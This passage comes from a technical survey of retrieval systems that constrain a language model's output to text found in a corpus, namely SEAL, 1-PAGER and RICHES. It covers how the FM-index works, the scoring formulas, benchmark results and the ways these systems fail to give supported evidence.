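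The index doesn't store the whole table. The first column is sorted, so a count for each character is enough to describe it. The index stores the last column in a *wavelet tree*, which can calculate occ(x, i) without reading through the column. Each node divides the characters into two groups and stores one bit per entry to record that entry's group.

The index can also leave out the original text, because the last column is enough to rebuild it. The text's final letter, C, is in the last column of row 1. It is the first C in that column, so it matches the first C in the first column, which is in row 5. The last column of row 5 gives the letter before it, A, and repeating the step recovers the whole string from back to front. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which applies the FM-index to internet-scale text, saves storage this way. It also stores the text positions of only a sample of rows, and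 works out the others by stepping back through the text until it reaches a sampled row.

### Searching in the direction that a model writes

The search above extends a string to the left, and the last column lists the characters that come before it. A language model generates text from left to right, so constraining its output requires a list of what can come next. As Pockrandt and colleagues explain, building the index on the reversed text solves this, because extending a string to the left in the reversed text extends it to the right in the original.

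The problem isn't visible with CABAC because it reads the same in both directions, so the original and reversed strings have the same table. In the table for CAB, the row that begins with A is `AB$C`, and the last column gives C, the letter before A. In the table for the reversed string, BAC, the row that begins with A is `AC$B`, and the last column gives B, the letter after A in CAB.

Bevilacqua and colleagues' diagram of SEAL shows "tax", "dioxide" and "atom" in the last column next to "carbon". These words follow "carbon" in English text, so the diagram only makes sense if the index covers the reversed corpus, though they don't mention reversing it. *MindRef* (2024), a later system that reuses the CABAC example, also reads possible next tokens from the last column.

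Suppose a model is writing a string from CABAC and starts with A. In the table, now read as the index of the reversed text, A begins rows 2 and 3. Their last column contains C and B, which are the two letters that follow an A in CABAC. If the model writes C, the rule gives row 6, whose last column contains only the end marker, so "AC" can't continue because it is at the end of the text.

### One decoding step

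SEAL does the same with words. When the model has written "carbon", the index has the range of rows for it, and the last column of that range lists the possible next tokens. In the diagram, these are "tax", "dioxide" and "atom". The decoder sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero. If "carbon monoxide" never occurs in the corpus, the model can't write "monoxide" next, however high its original score. Beam search keeps the 15 best partial strings, the index updates the range for each, and the process repeats for up to ten tokens.

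Such a mask can be applied before or after the model converts its scores to probabilities, and the two methods give different results. Bevilacqua and colleagues describe masking before the conversion, which rescales the probabilities of the permitted tokens so that they add up to 1. If only one token is permitted, it gets a probability of 1, even if it would be very unlikely without the mask. GENRE masks after the conversion and does not rescale, so an unlikely continuation still lowers a title's score. De Cao and colleagues tried both methods and found masking after the conversion more effective for titles.

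The time a lookup takes does not depend on the size of the corpus. Counting the occurrences of a string n takes time proportional to |n| log |V|, where |n| is its length in tokens and |V| is the size of the model's vocabulary. Listing every token that can follow takes time at most proportional to |V| log |V|. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 16. But memory use and the time needed to build the index do grow in proportion to the corpus. Building the index for the 21 million passages took about six hours on a single processor thread.

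Most of SEAL's running time goes to the language model. On one GPU, SEAL took about 35 minutes to run searches for every test question in Natural Questions with 15 beams, and about 16 minutes with five. Bevilacqua and colleagues cite about 30 minutes for DPR, a standard vector-based system.

### Choosing distinctive strings

SEAL uses BART, a model with about 400 million parameters, far fewer than GopherCite. Bevilacqua and colleagues trained it on questions paired with ten-token strings from the passages that answer them. They favoured strings that shared more characters with the question, because choosing strings at random did not work well. They also trained the model to write page titles and to predict one part of a document from another.

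Ranking strings by the model's probability alone favors short strings, because adding a token can never make a string more probable. "Earthquake" always scores at least as well as "earthquake prediction", although the longer string is more useful for choosing which passage to return. Very common phrases may also score well while matching thousands of irrelevant passages.

SEAL corrects for both by comparing the probability of a string n given the question q with how common the string is in the corpus:

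P(n) = occurrences of n in the corpus / tokens in the corpus

odds(p) = p / (1 − p)

w(n, q) = log odds(P(n | q)) − log odds(P(n)), or 0 if this difference is negative

The weight w is high when the question makes a string much more likely than its frequency in the corpus would suggest, and zero when the question makes it no more likely. Some invented figures show the effect:

| String | Model's probability, P(n given q) | Corpus frequency, P(n) | Weight, w |
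|---|---|---|---|
| "earthquake prediction" | 0.01 | 0.0000001 | 11.5 |
| "is a" | 0.05 | 0.002 | 3.3 |

The model considers "is a" five times as likely, but "earthquake prediction" gets a much higher weight because it is so rare.

### Combining several strings to rank passages

Many passages may contain the same best string, and a passage may have its relevant phrases scattered across several sentences. SEAL therefore adds up the contributions of all the generated strings that a passage d contains:

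W(d, q) = Σ w(n, q)^α × cover(n)

cover(n) = 1 − β + β × (share of n's distinct tokens that appear in no higher-weighted string)

Bevilacqua and colleagues set α to 2 and β to 0.8 after tuning them on Natural Questions. The cover term reduces the credit for repetition. A string also counts only if at least one of its occurrences in the passage doesn't overlap a higher-weighted string that already counts.

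Suppose that a passage contains three of the generated strings, in separate places, and that each word is one token:

| String | w | w² | New tokens | cover | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "earthquake prediction" | 11 | 121 | 2 of 2 | 1.0 | 121.0 |
| "prediction methods" | 10 | 100 | 1 of 2 | 0.6 | 60.0 |
| "earthquake methods" | 8 | 64 | 0 of 2 | 0.2 | 12.8 |

The total is 193.8. A passage with a single match of weight 13 would score 169, even though that match has a higher weight than any of these three.

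The candidates include every partial string that beam search considered, and single tokens from the first step. With token-by-token masking, the search can discard the right string because its opening scores poorly, a weakness that *RetroLLM* (2024) later examined. The variety of candidates probably gives SEAL some protection against this.

### Results on Natural Questions

The table compares SEAL with other search systems of the time. The "top" columns give the percentage of questions for which at least one of the first 5, 20 or 100 passages contained the answer. Exact match is the score of a separate model that wrote an answer from the first 100 passages.

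| System | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 | Exact match | Index size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches shared words) | 43.6 | 62.9 | 78.1 | 40.4 | 18.8 GB |
| GAR (BM25 with model-written additions to the question) | 59.3 | 73.9 | 85.0 | 46.2 | 18.8 GB |
| DPR (compares vectors) | 68.3 | 80.1 | 86.1 | 47.2 | 64.6 GB |
| DSI-BART (writes codes that identify passages) | 28.3 | 47.3 | 65.5 | 31.4 | – |
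| SEAL, ranking by the best string | 43.9 | 65.8 | 81.1 | 42.9 | 8.8 GB |
| SEAL, combining strings | 61.3 | 76.2 | 86.3 | 48.0 | 8.8 GB |

SEAL matched DPR when scored on the top 100 passages but was 7 points behind on the top five. That gap matters for citation because a reader is unlikely to look through 100 passages. Combining strings raised SEAL's top-5 score by more than 17 points, so a single string, even one that occurs word for word in the corpus, was often a poor guide to the right passage. These scores also don't measure whether a passage supports the answer, because a passage can contain "25" without giving anyone's age.

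SEAL's index was about a seventh the size of DPR's. It was also smaller than the 13.4 GB of plain text it was built from, which SEAL doesn't have to store separately. DPR's vectors were uncompressed in this comparison, and compressing them would narrow the gap but reduce accuracy somewhat.

DSI-BART is a reimplementation of DSI, a generative system whose identifiers are codes instead of text. On a corpus of about 200,000 documents, it found a correct document among its first ten results for 63.6% of questions, compared with 74.5% for SEAL and 71.2% for GENRE. With 21 million passages it fell much further behind, possibly because the model has to memorise which code belongs to which passage. SEAL's identifiers are pieces of the passages themselves, so the model can often predict them from the question.

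Later systems outperformed SEAL. Tang and colleagues compared it with newer systems on about a million passages, measuring how often the first result was the right one. On Natural Questions, SEAL scored 36.8%, a fine-tuned version of the vector-based system BGE scored 53.4%, and Self-Retrieval, which is also generative, scored 62.2% with a model about seven times the size of SEAL's. But the fine-tuned BGE was slightly better than Self-Retrieval over the first five results (80.2% against 79.3%).

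### Results on KILT, and how often the answer and the page were both right

KILT is a collection of tasks, including question answering and fact checking, that all use the same copy of Wikipedia. Bevilacqua and colleagues divided that copy into about 36 million passages and tested SEAL on seven datasets. They measured R-precision. If annotators marked R passages as evidence, R-precision is the share of the top R results that are marked passages. When there is only one marked passage, the score is 1 if SEAL ranks it first and 0 otherwise.

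SEAL averaged 54.5. The best competing system trained on the same questions averaged 43.9, and one that also used tens of millions of synthetic questions reached 51.0. SEAL would have averaged 27.6 if it had ranked by the best string alone. GENRE was still better at the coarser task of finding the right page, averaging 71.8 against about 69 for SEAL. Titles seem to be good identifiers for pages, but they don't distinguish between passages on the same page.

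KILT also has a combined score, which counts an answer only if it is correct and the system found the right page. On Natural Questions, SEAL's page-level R-precision was 63.2, and the separate answering model was correct 53.7% of the time. Those averages are compatible with a combined score anywhere from about 17% to 54%. The actual score was 38.8%, slightly above the 34% expected if finding the page and answering correctly were independent. So for roughly 15% of questions, the answer was correct but the system had not found the page annotators had marked. Some of these answers may have had good evidence on another page, and finding the right page does not guarantee that the passage supports the answer.

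### How much the constraint contributed

Bevilacqua and colleagues also ran SEAL without the mask, letting the model write freely and then discarding every string not found in the corpus. This is close to the test missing for GopherCite, since the model and the questions stay the same.

| Scoring | Constraint | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best string | On | 65.8 | 81.1 |
| Best string | Off, with invalid strings discarded | 65.3 | 80.1 |
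| Combined strings | On | 76.2 | 86.3 |
| Combined strings | Off, with invalid strings discarded | 76.2 | 86.2 |

The mask made almost no difference to the full system, because checking the strings after generation worked nearly as well. SEAL generates so many strings that it can lose some without much harm, and after training on short extracts from the corpus, the model probably wrote plenty of valid ones without the mask. GENRE gained more from its constraint, perhaps because it needs one complete title to be exactly right. A system that has to produce a single long quotation may also benefit more, since one wrong token would spoil it, but SEAL's results don't test this because its strings are at most ten tokens long.

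### What SEAL leaves to another model

SEAL only finds passages. To answer questions, Bevilacqua and colleagues gave the first 100 passages it retrieved to a separate model, Fusion-in-Decoder, which wrote its answers without any constraint. The mask therefore guarantees that SEAL's search strings occur in the corpus, but not that the answer occurs there or that any passage supports it.

The strings SEAL generates would often make bad evidence. For the question "can you predict earthquakes", its highest-scoring string was "earthquakes can be predicted", which occurs once in the corpus. The two passages SEAL returned say that most seismologists doubt that a reliable warning system exists, and that most scientists are pessimistic about prediction. The string worked well as a search term, but as a quotation it would have suggested the opposite of what the passages say. Bevilacqua and colleagues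 warn about this kind of misquotation, such as when a model copies a statement that is criticised later in the original document, and they recommend letting users check the source text. *1-PAGER* (2023) later extended SEAL's index so that one model could find the evidence and write the answer in the same pass.

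## 1-PAGER, which narrows the corpus to one passage while it answers

Google researchers built 1-PAGER in 2023 to return an answer and a passage from one model in one pass. Like SEAL, it generates short strings that occur in the corpus, but only a few of them, one after another. Each of these keywords eliminates every passage that doesn't contain it, and the last keyword is the answer.

### Search paths

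*1-PAGER* calls this sequence of keywords a *search path*. In its opening example, the model writes "Economy of India", which keeps only the passages containing that phrase. It then writes "Agriculture", which keeps those that contain both, and finally "23%", which narrows the set again and serves as the answer.

For a set of passages D and a keyword k, the passages that survive are

F(D, k) = {d in D : d contains k}

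and after the path k₁, k₂, …, kₜ, the remaining set is

Dₜ = F(D, k₁) ∩ F(D, k₂) ∩ … ∩ F(D, kₜ)

Suppose the corpus had only four passages:

| Passage | Contains "Economy of India" | Contains "Agriculture" | Percentage it mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | Yes | Yes | 23% |
| d₂ | Yes | Yes | None |
| d₃ | Yes | No | 8% |
| d₄ | No | Yes | 19% |

The first keyword narrows the corpus to d₁, d₂ and d₃, the second to d₁ and d₂, and "23%" to d₁. After the first two keywords, the model can no longer write "8%" or "19%", although both occur in the corpus. SEAL's constraint would allow either.

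The keywords can appear anywhere in a passage and in any order, so the constraint ensures that "23%" occurs within about 100 words of "Agriculture", but not that 23% is agriculture's share.

To teach a model to write such paths, the researchers took 55,000 questions from Natural Questions, each with a passage known to contain the answer. A program picked phrases of up to five tokens from the passage until fewer than ten passages in the corpus matched, then added the answer. This produced 310,000 paths, 88% of which began with the page title. Training on phrases picked mainly for their overlap with the question gave an exact match score of 22.6%, which rose to 27.2% when a language model rescored the phrases.

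When several passages remain, the system returns one of them arbitrarily. This happens often, since only about half of the paths on the test questions match exactly one passage.

### Why the permitted tokens cost more to find

If the model has written part of a keyword, k, and the surviving passages are D, the permitted next tokens are

C(k, D) = {x : some passage in D contains k followed by x}

The model may also end the keyword or the whole path at any point. After "Ten", for example, it can write any token that follows "Ten" somewhere in the corpus. Once it has finished "Ten Commandments", the next keyword can only use text from passages that contain that phrase.

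SEAL can look up the permitted tokens for the whole corpus in a single range of the FM-index's rows. But the index sorts its rows by text, not by passage, so the occurrences in the surviving passages are scattered through that range. If 2,000 passages survive and the model has written "the", the index can quickly list every token that follows "the" in Wikipedia, but a program has to go through the 2,000 passages to find which tokens follow it there.

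Each step takes less computation as the path gets longer and fewer passages remain. The system also stores the list of passages for each keyword, and it skips the mask when a step looks likely to need too much computation. As a result, slightly under 1% of finished paths match no passage, and a later check can discard them. Even with these shortcuts, *1-PAGER* describes the process as computationally intensive and suggests that it may need a new kind of index.

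### Accuracy on Natural Questions

The model is a version of T5 with about 11 billion parameters, and the corpus is the same set of 100-word Wikipedia passages that SEAL searched. In the table, a "reader" is a separate T5 model of the same size that answers from the top passage alone. As in SEAL's results, a passage counts as right if it contains a reference answer.

| System | Top passage right (%) | Exact match (%) |
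|---|---|---|
| Closed-book T5 | – | 26.8 |
| BM25 with reader | 23.6 | 17.9 |
| SEAL with reader | 37.9 | 29.4 |
| Search paths, no constraint | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| 1-PAGER (search paths with constraint) | 46.3 | 31.7 |
| 1-PAGER's passage with reader | 46.3 | 34.2 |
| DPR with reader | 46.5 | 35.6 |

Writing a path before the answer added 2.5 points to the closed-book score, even when the path wasn't constrained to the corpus. *1-PAGER* compares this to the benefit of step-by-step reasoning. Adding the constraint raised the score by another 2.4 points and the share of right passages by 17 points. Unlike GopherCite's mask, the constraint applies to the answer itself, and on balance it helped.

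Some of that gain may be due to wording. The reference answers in Natural Questions come from Wikipedia pages, so a model that has to copy from Wikipedia is more likely to match them exactly.

1-PAGER's answer has to occur in its passage. So, at least by string matching, nearly all of the 31.7% of questions where its answer matched the reference are among the 46.3% where its passage contained a reference answer. For roughly another 15% of questions, the passage contained a reference answer but the model gave a different one.

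1-PAGER never reads the passage it returns. The model's only input is the question and its own keywords, which the index checks against the corpus. Giving the same passages to a reader recovered 2.5 points but required a second model. DPR with a reader was still more accurate on this dataset. On two other sets of questions, which none of the systems had been trained on, 1-PAGER scored higher, with 20.5% against 17.3% on WebQuestions and 36.4% against 35.0% on CuratedTREC.

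SEAL produces a better list of candidate passages than 1-PAGER. With a beam of five, one of the first five passages was right for 62.8% of questions with SEAL, compared with 50.8% with 1-PAGER. SEAL typically uses 32 keywords, so one bad keyword has little effect, but in 1-PAGER a single wrong keyword can permanently eliminate the right passage. SEAL's model is much smaller, which makes the two hard to compare directly.

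### When the constraint costs accuracy

The constraint only paid off with a wider beam. The table shows exact match, with the answer always taken from the single best path.

| System | Beam of 1 | Beam of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book T5 | 26.7 | 26.8 |
| Search paths, no constraint | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| Search paths with constraint | 28.7 | 31.7 |

The drop from 29.0 to 28.7 is about 11 of the 3,610 test questions, so it could easily be chance. With a beam of one, the mask can only lose an answer when the unconstrained path matches no passage, because on a matching path it permits the model's preferred token at every step. Without the mask, the model can generate a keyword that matches no remaining passage and still reach the right answer. The mask forces it to choose another keyword, which may leave only passages that don't contain that answer.

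*1-PAGER* gives two main causes. In some cases, the model had memorised the answer but no single passage contained what was needed, partly because articles in the corpus are split into 100-word pieces. The inequality from Nguyen and colleagues does not help in these cases, because the constraint blocks the correct answer.

Answers that require a calculation have the same problem. From the passage about George Harrison's age, 1-PAGER could answer "25" only because he happened to be born on the 25th of February. If he had been born on the 24th, the passage would have supported the answer just as well, but the constraint would have blocked it.

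The other cause is that the first keywords may narrow the corpus to a set of passages with no good continuation. A beam of five helps because the decoder can switch to another path. The beam added 3 points with the constraint and only 0.3 without it.

For this to work, the decoder must mask without rescaling, as GENRE does. One test question asked where the butchers in the Slaughterhouse Cases, a set of American lawsuits, lived. With rescaling, the system chose the path "Slaughterhouse Five", "but". Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

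| First keyword | Its probability | Best permitted next token | All permitted tokens | Path score, no rescaling | Path score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slaughterhouse Five" | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| "Slaughterhouse cases" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The model assigns a very low probability to every permitted continuation of the first path, which is a good sign that the path is wrong. Rescaling hides this by dividing 0.002 by 0.004, which gives 0.5. Without rescaling, 1-PAGER switched to "Slaughterhouse cases", "Butcher", which concerns the right subject but contains nothing about where anyone lived.

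### The same words, split into different tokens

Another test question was "who sang i ran all the way home". The song's Wikipedia page is titled "Sorry (I Ran All the Way Home)", and the model's first choice of keyword began "I Ran All the Way Home". Those words are in the title, but the search found no match.

The FM-index compares tokens rather than letters. The tokeniser treats "(I" differently from "I", so the keyword begins with different tokens in the model's output and in the corpus. The decoder therefore dropped a good keyword and used worse ones.

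The researchers partly fixed this by adding the surrounding punctuation to some of the answers in the training data, so that the model would learn to write "(I Ran". Exact match rose from 26.4% to 28.7%, nearly as large a gain as the constraint itself gave with a beam of five, although this change had nothing to do with evidence.

Larger models may not solve the problem. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, studied what happens when a prompt ends partway through a token. After "natural language processin", a small Llama model gave "g" a probability of 0.002, because "processing" was almost always a single token in its training data. In tests on Chinese, German and computer code, cutting a token in two made the correct continuation about a thousand times less likely, and larger models did no better. This mostly doesn't happen in ordinary English text because tokens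 rarely run across a space, but punctuation often merges with neighbouring characters. Forcing the model to use unusual splits to make the strings match would therefore be risky.

An index built on characters would avoid the mismatch. *Infini-gram mini* indexes raw bytes instead of tokens, and in bytes "I Ran All the Way Home" does occur inside the bracketed title. The decoder would then have to compute at each step which tokens fit the permitted bytes.

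Tokenisation is still among the failures listed in *Understanding and Debugging Failures in N-Gram-Based Generative Retrieval* (Takacs, Bracher and Vakulenko, 2026). For instance, a model generating "encephalitis" may start with the token "enc" and then be unable to finish the word because the corpus allows only "encode". Takacs et al. tested SEAL and a related system and found that about 85% of the generated strings were single tokens. They suspect that some of these were beginnings of words that the model could not complete under the index's constraints, but they did not isolate the cause.

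### An answer that is in the corpus but has no support

Asked when the Isle of Wight became an island, 1-PAGER produced the path "Isle of Wight", "1890", "1890". The reference answer is "During the last Ice Age".

This path satisfies the constraint. Some passage contains both "Isle of Wight" and "1890", as expected, since the island became an administrative county that year. Repeating "1890" doesn't narrow the set, because every remaining passage already contains it. The answer has a definite location in the corpus, but a passage about county government is no evidence that the sea cut off the island in 1890.

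In other cases the path itself contains useful evidence. For a question about the number of episodes in a season of *Grey's Anatomy*, the model wrote the title, then "season consists of 24 episodes", then "24". The constraint treats this path and the one about the Isle of Wight in exactly the same way. (In a small share of paths, the model states the answer first and then looks for keywords to go with it.)

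*1-PAGER* does not measure how often its passages support its answers, so the 46.3% can't be read as a support score. Jain and the same two colleagues later wrote that isolated keywords limit how much context the model can use.

### Restricting answers to valid names

A constraint can also raise accuracy without providing any evidence. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) restrict a model's answers to a list of names to measure what it already knows without penalizing differences in wording.

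For each question, a program looks up the kind of fact it asks about in YAGO, a database of facts, and lists every name recorded for facts of that kind. If the question is what the Washington Square Arch is made of, the list contains the materials of all sorts of objects. The names go into a prefix tree, and the model can write one or more of them but nothing else. El Hamdani and colleagues tested this on 19,137 questions and scored the answers by F1:

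| Permitted answers | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 32.3 | 20.8 |
| Any of 3.6 million names | 35.8 | 29.1 |
| Names that fit the kind of question | 46.0 | 33.0 |

Part of the improvement comes from wording. For example, the reference answer to a question about what an arch was made of was "Tuckahoe marble". A model that answered "marble" without the constraint got no credit, but it gave the full name when the constraint was applied.

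But the shorter lists also rule out wrong answers, and for the larger model this accounts for about three quarters of the gain. Putting the list in the prompt, with no constraint, raised the smaller model's score to 32.5, almost as high as the constraint did. So the higher scores partly reflect help from the list, not only knowledge that stricter scoring had missed.

Nguyen and colleagues call this kind of rule a *validity constraint* because it removes answers that could not be right. It works well when the correct answer is certain to remain, as it is here, because the questions and the lists come from the same database. 1-PAGER can't guarantee this, because the correct answer may not occur in any passage that contains its keywords.

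In return, 1-PAGER gives the reader a passage to check. El Hamdani and colleagues' method confirms that "Tuckahoe marble" is the name of a material, but nothing in the list connects it to the arch. In their own example, the question is which teams Lionel Messi has played for, and the model's answer includes the Spain national football team. The name is valid but the answer is wrong, and the method supplies no source that would reveal the mistake.

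## RICHES, which alternates free text with sentences from the corpus

1-PAGER's evidence was a handful of keywords, and its answer had to be one of them. The three researchers who built 1-PAGER dropped both restrictions in RICHES, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The model writes a short hint about what to find, then a full sentence that must occur in an index built from Wikipedia. It repeats these two steps as often as necessary, then answers in its own words. One model does all of this in a single pass, without a separate search component.

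Jain and colleagues used PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model from 2023, without training it for the task. They put three worked examples in the prompt and asked for one to three pieces of evidence, each a complete sentence that doesn't begin with a word like "it" or "he".

### One question, step by step

In an example from Jain and colleagues, the question is which government position the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* held. The question doesn't name her, so a search for its own words could easily miss the passage about her career. RICHES produces the following:

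| Part of the output | Text | Must it occur in the index? |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Corliss Archer's actress in Kiss and Tell | No |
| Evidence | "Shirley Temple starred as Corliss Archer in Kiss and Tell" | Yes |
| Hint | Shirley Temple's government position | No |
| Evidence | "Shirley Temple Black served as Chief of Protocol of the United States" | Yes |
| Answer | Chief of Protocol of the United States | No |

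The model marks where each piece of evidence begins and ends, and the decoder applies the constraint only between those marks. At each step the model can use everything generated so far, so once the name Shirley Temple appears in the evidence, the model can write its next hint about her. Researchers call questions like this *multi-hop* because answering them requires combining facts from different places.

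Unlike GopherCite, RICHES writes its evidence before its answer, so the answer can depend on the evidence. The answer can still contradict it, however. When asked who in the Bible had a baby at 100, RICHES retrieved sentences giving Sarah's age as 90 and Abraham's as 100 when Isaac was born, but answered "Sarah and Abraham".

Good evidence may also leave out other correct answers. Temple was the US ambassador to Ghana and later to Czechoslovakia, but a reader could not learn this from the output above.

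### The rule as a formula

Let x be the prompt, y the whole output, and K the set of strings that count as evidence. If q₁, q₂, … are the pieces of evidence in y, then

P(y | x, K) = (1 / Z) × 1_K(q₁) × 1_K(q₂) × … × P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × …

The indicator 1_K(q) is 1 if q is in K and 0 otherwise, so a single invented piece of evidence gives the whole output a probability of zero. Hints and answers have no indicator. Z is the total probability that the unconstrained model gives to valid outputs, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

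One test question asks who played Ben Stone in the television series *Law & Order*. Without the constraint, PaLM 2 wrote that it was Jerry Orbach. With it, the model wrote "Ben Stone was played by Michael Moriarty", which is correct. Some invented probabilities show how the formula can produce this change:

| Evidence in the output | In the index? | Probability without the rule | Probability with the rule |
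|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Stone was played by Jerry Orbach | No | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben Stone was played by Michael Moriarty | Yes | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Some other sentence from the index | Yes | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Here Z is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. In practice, the decoder masks invalid tokens one at a time, as SEAL does, instead of calculating Z, so it doesn't reproduce these probabilities exactly.

Jain and colleagues give two more cases in which the constraint corrected the model's memory. In one, it changed the model's answer for the number of segments in a Terry's Chocolate Orange from 32 to 20. They picked these cases as illustrations and don't report how often the constraint replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

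### A wide beam for evidence, a narrow one for hints

Generating evidence requires a wide beam because the first words limit how the evidence can end. Free-text hints can waste that width on paraphrases. For example, "Shirley Temple's government position", "Shirley Temple's government job" and "government post of Shirley Temple" would take up three places in the beam but lead to the same evidence.

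RICHES uses an *adaptive beam* to avoid this. It extends a hint with only the most probable token, but tries as many next tokens for a piece of evidence as the beam has places (ten in the final system). The table shows what hints and the adaptive beam contributed. F1 gives an answer partial credit for the words it shares with the reference answer.

| Version | Natural Questions F1 | Natural Questions AutoAIS | HotpotQA F1 | HotpotQA AutoAIS |
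|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints, ordinary beam | 37.9 | 57.5 | 39.2 | 33.9 |
| Hints, ordinary beam | 36.9 | 51.5 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
| Hints, adaptive beam | 40.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 36.5 |

With an ordinary beam, hints made every score worse. They helped only when they stopped competing with the evidence for space.

Beam size mattered far more. On Natural Questions, F1 was 19.3 with a beam of one, 35.8 with five and 40.2 with ten. AutoAIS rose from 26.1 to 58.7 and then only to 59.2.

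The closed-book baseline used the same model and prompt with greedy decoding, but could generate evidence that wasn't in the corpus. Its F1 was 41.4. The constraint therefore lowered F1 by about 22 points when RICHES used a beam of one, and a beam of ten recovered nearly all of that loss. 1-PAGER lost almost nothing with a beam of one, perhaps because it was trained on paths from the corpus and had to match only a few short keywords, while RICHES has to match a whole sentence.

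### An index of rewritten sentences

Jain and colleagues tried several units of text as evidence. They measured how often the top hit was right on Natural Questions:

| Unit that the model had to write | Top hit right (%) |
|---|---|
| Page title, section title and paragraph | 15.5 |
| Paragraph | 19.0 |
| Sentence with titles | 19.1 |
| Page and section titles only | 19.5 |
| Sentence | 20.6 |
| Proposition | 33.9 |

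A *proposition* here is a short sentence that states one fact and makes sense by itself. For example, "He has 7M followers on Twitter" becomes "Tom Cruise has 7M followers on Twitter".

Propositions suit a model that writes from left to right, because they tend to start with their subject. For example, one test question was who holds the record for the most world records. The relevant Wikipedia sentence begins with how many records Ashrita Furman has set, and the fact that this is itself a record comes only at the end. With ordinary sentences as evidence, the system instead produced one about an unnamed man's Twitter followers, but with propositions it produced "Ashrita Furman holds the Guinness world record for the most Guinness world records."

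This helps only if the model can guess how the sentence starts. For a question about the name of D.J.'s boyfriend in the sitcom *Full House*, the useful proposition begins "Steve Hale was D.J.'s boyfriend", and Jain and colleagues point out that the model must already know the answer to write that opening.

The propositions come from *Dense X Retrieval*, in which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 split 42,000 passages into propositions and then trained a smaller model to imitate it. That model split about 41 million Wikipedia passages into 257 million propositions, averaging 11 words each.

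The text that RICHES matches word for word was written by another model. For example, one correct piece of evidence reads "Sabrina the Teenage Witch had 163 episodes", but the Wikipedia passage behind it reads "The series ran for seven seasons totaling 163 episodes." The constraint guarantees only that the sentence is in the index, whereas GopherCite's quotations come from the page itself.

### What a reader still has to check

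Each proposition is linked to its source passage, but a reader has to open that passage to see whether the rewriting changed anything. In one proposition, the Beatles have more number-one hits on the Billboard Hot 100 than any other act. The original sentence begins "As of 2017", but the rewriting dropped the date.

The reader also has to check what the source passage is about. RICHES retrieved "The girl in the music video is Teresa Lourenco" for a question about who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" is. That sentence is in the index, but its source describes a video by Lenny Kravitz. The reader can't detect the mistake from the sentence alone because it names neither the song nor the artist.

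Chen and colleagues checked 445 propositions from 50 random passages by hand. The source passage did not fully support six of them (1.3%), and 14 (3.1%) did not make sense without their context. Both rates are low, but if the first held across the whole index, about 3.5 million propositions would lack full support from their source passages.

AutoAIS can't detect such errors in RICHES, because Jain and colleagues gave it only the joined propositions as evidence, not the original passages. Its score measures whether the propositions support the answer, not whether Wikipedia does. To check the answer against Wikipedia on the multi-hop datasets, a reader may have to open two or three passages.

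### Accuracy and support on three datasets

Jain and colleagues tested RICHES on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, 7,405 two-step questions from HotpotQA, and 2,412 questions from MuSiQue that take two to four steps. They compared it with systems built on GTR, a vector-based search model with 11 billion parameters. In the iterative system, PaLM 2 splits the question into simpler ones and GTR finds a passage for each, for up to four steps. Every system used the medium-sized PaLM 2 except the one in the last row.

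| System | Natural Questions F1 | AutoAIS | HotpotQA F1 | AutoAIS | MuSiQue F1 | AutoAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 41.4 | – | 39.1 | – | 18.3 | – |
| GTR, one passage | 41.9 | 48.7 | 34.9 | 19.6 | 7.2 | 17.9 |
| GTR, two propositions | 36.6 | 63.2 | 27.4 | 18.5 | 10.5 | 20.4 |
| Iterative search | 34.4 | 66.8 | 34.2 | 30.9 | 17.5 | 38.4 |
| RICHES | 40.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 36.5 | 19.1 | 39.6 |
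| RICHES, large PaLM 2 | 46.7 | 59.6 | 51.1 | 35.6 | 28.2 | 37.5 |

On Natural Questions, RICHES scored 3.6 points higher than GTR with propositions on F1 but 4.0 points lower on AutoAIS. Iterative search had the best-supported answers but the lowest F1, much the same trade-off as in the systems that Bohnet and colleagues tested.

RICHES lost little accuracy by attaching evidence. Its F1 was 1.2 points below the closed-book score on Natural Questions and slightly above it on the other two datasets. Because the scores are so close, it is unclear how much the evidence contributed to the answers.

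Support scores on the multi-hop datasets are poor, with AutoAIS below 40 on both, even though every piece of evidence came from the index. Errors in the metric may explain some of the shortfall, but Jain and colleagues report no human ratings to check it against. It is also hard to tell from the averages how many answers were both correct and supported. If the correctness and support scores on Natural Questions are treated as shares of answers, that number could be anywhere from none to about 40%.

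The larger PaLM 2 raised F1 by about 10 points on HotpotQA and 9 on MuSiQue, but its answers were no better supported. Jain and colleagues don't give a closed-book score for this model, so the gain may come from facts stored in the larger model's parameters.

### How little text the baselines were given

GTR supplied either one passage, averaging about 59 words, or two propositions, totaling about 22 words. Jain and colleagues chose these amounts to match RICHES, which generated an average of 1.6 propositions per question on Natural Questions, 2.5 on HotpotQA and 2.8 on MuSiQue. This is a reasonable way to test which method finds better evidence when both can return only a small amount of text.

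The GTR baseline is a poor guide to how well retrieve-then-read can do, because such systems usually read far more than one passage. Chen and colleagues ran a smaller version of GTR on Natural Questions with a model trained to answer from many passages at once. Increasing the number of passages from five to 20 raised exact match from 39.8 to 46.1. On multi-hop questions, a single passage often lacks one of the facts needed, so GTR's low scores there are expected.

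The prompts also favoured RICHES. The model that answered from GTR's text had instructions to use only that text, and to reply "Cannot answer" if the text wasn't relevant. That reply scores zero F1. RICHES had no such instruction and could fall back on knowledge from its training.

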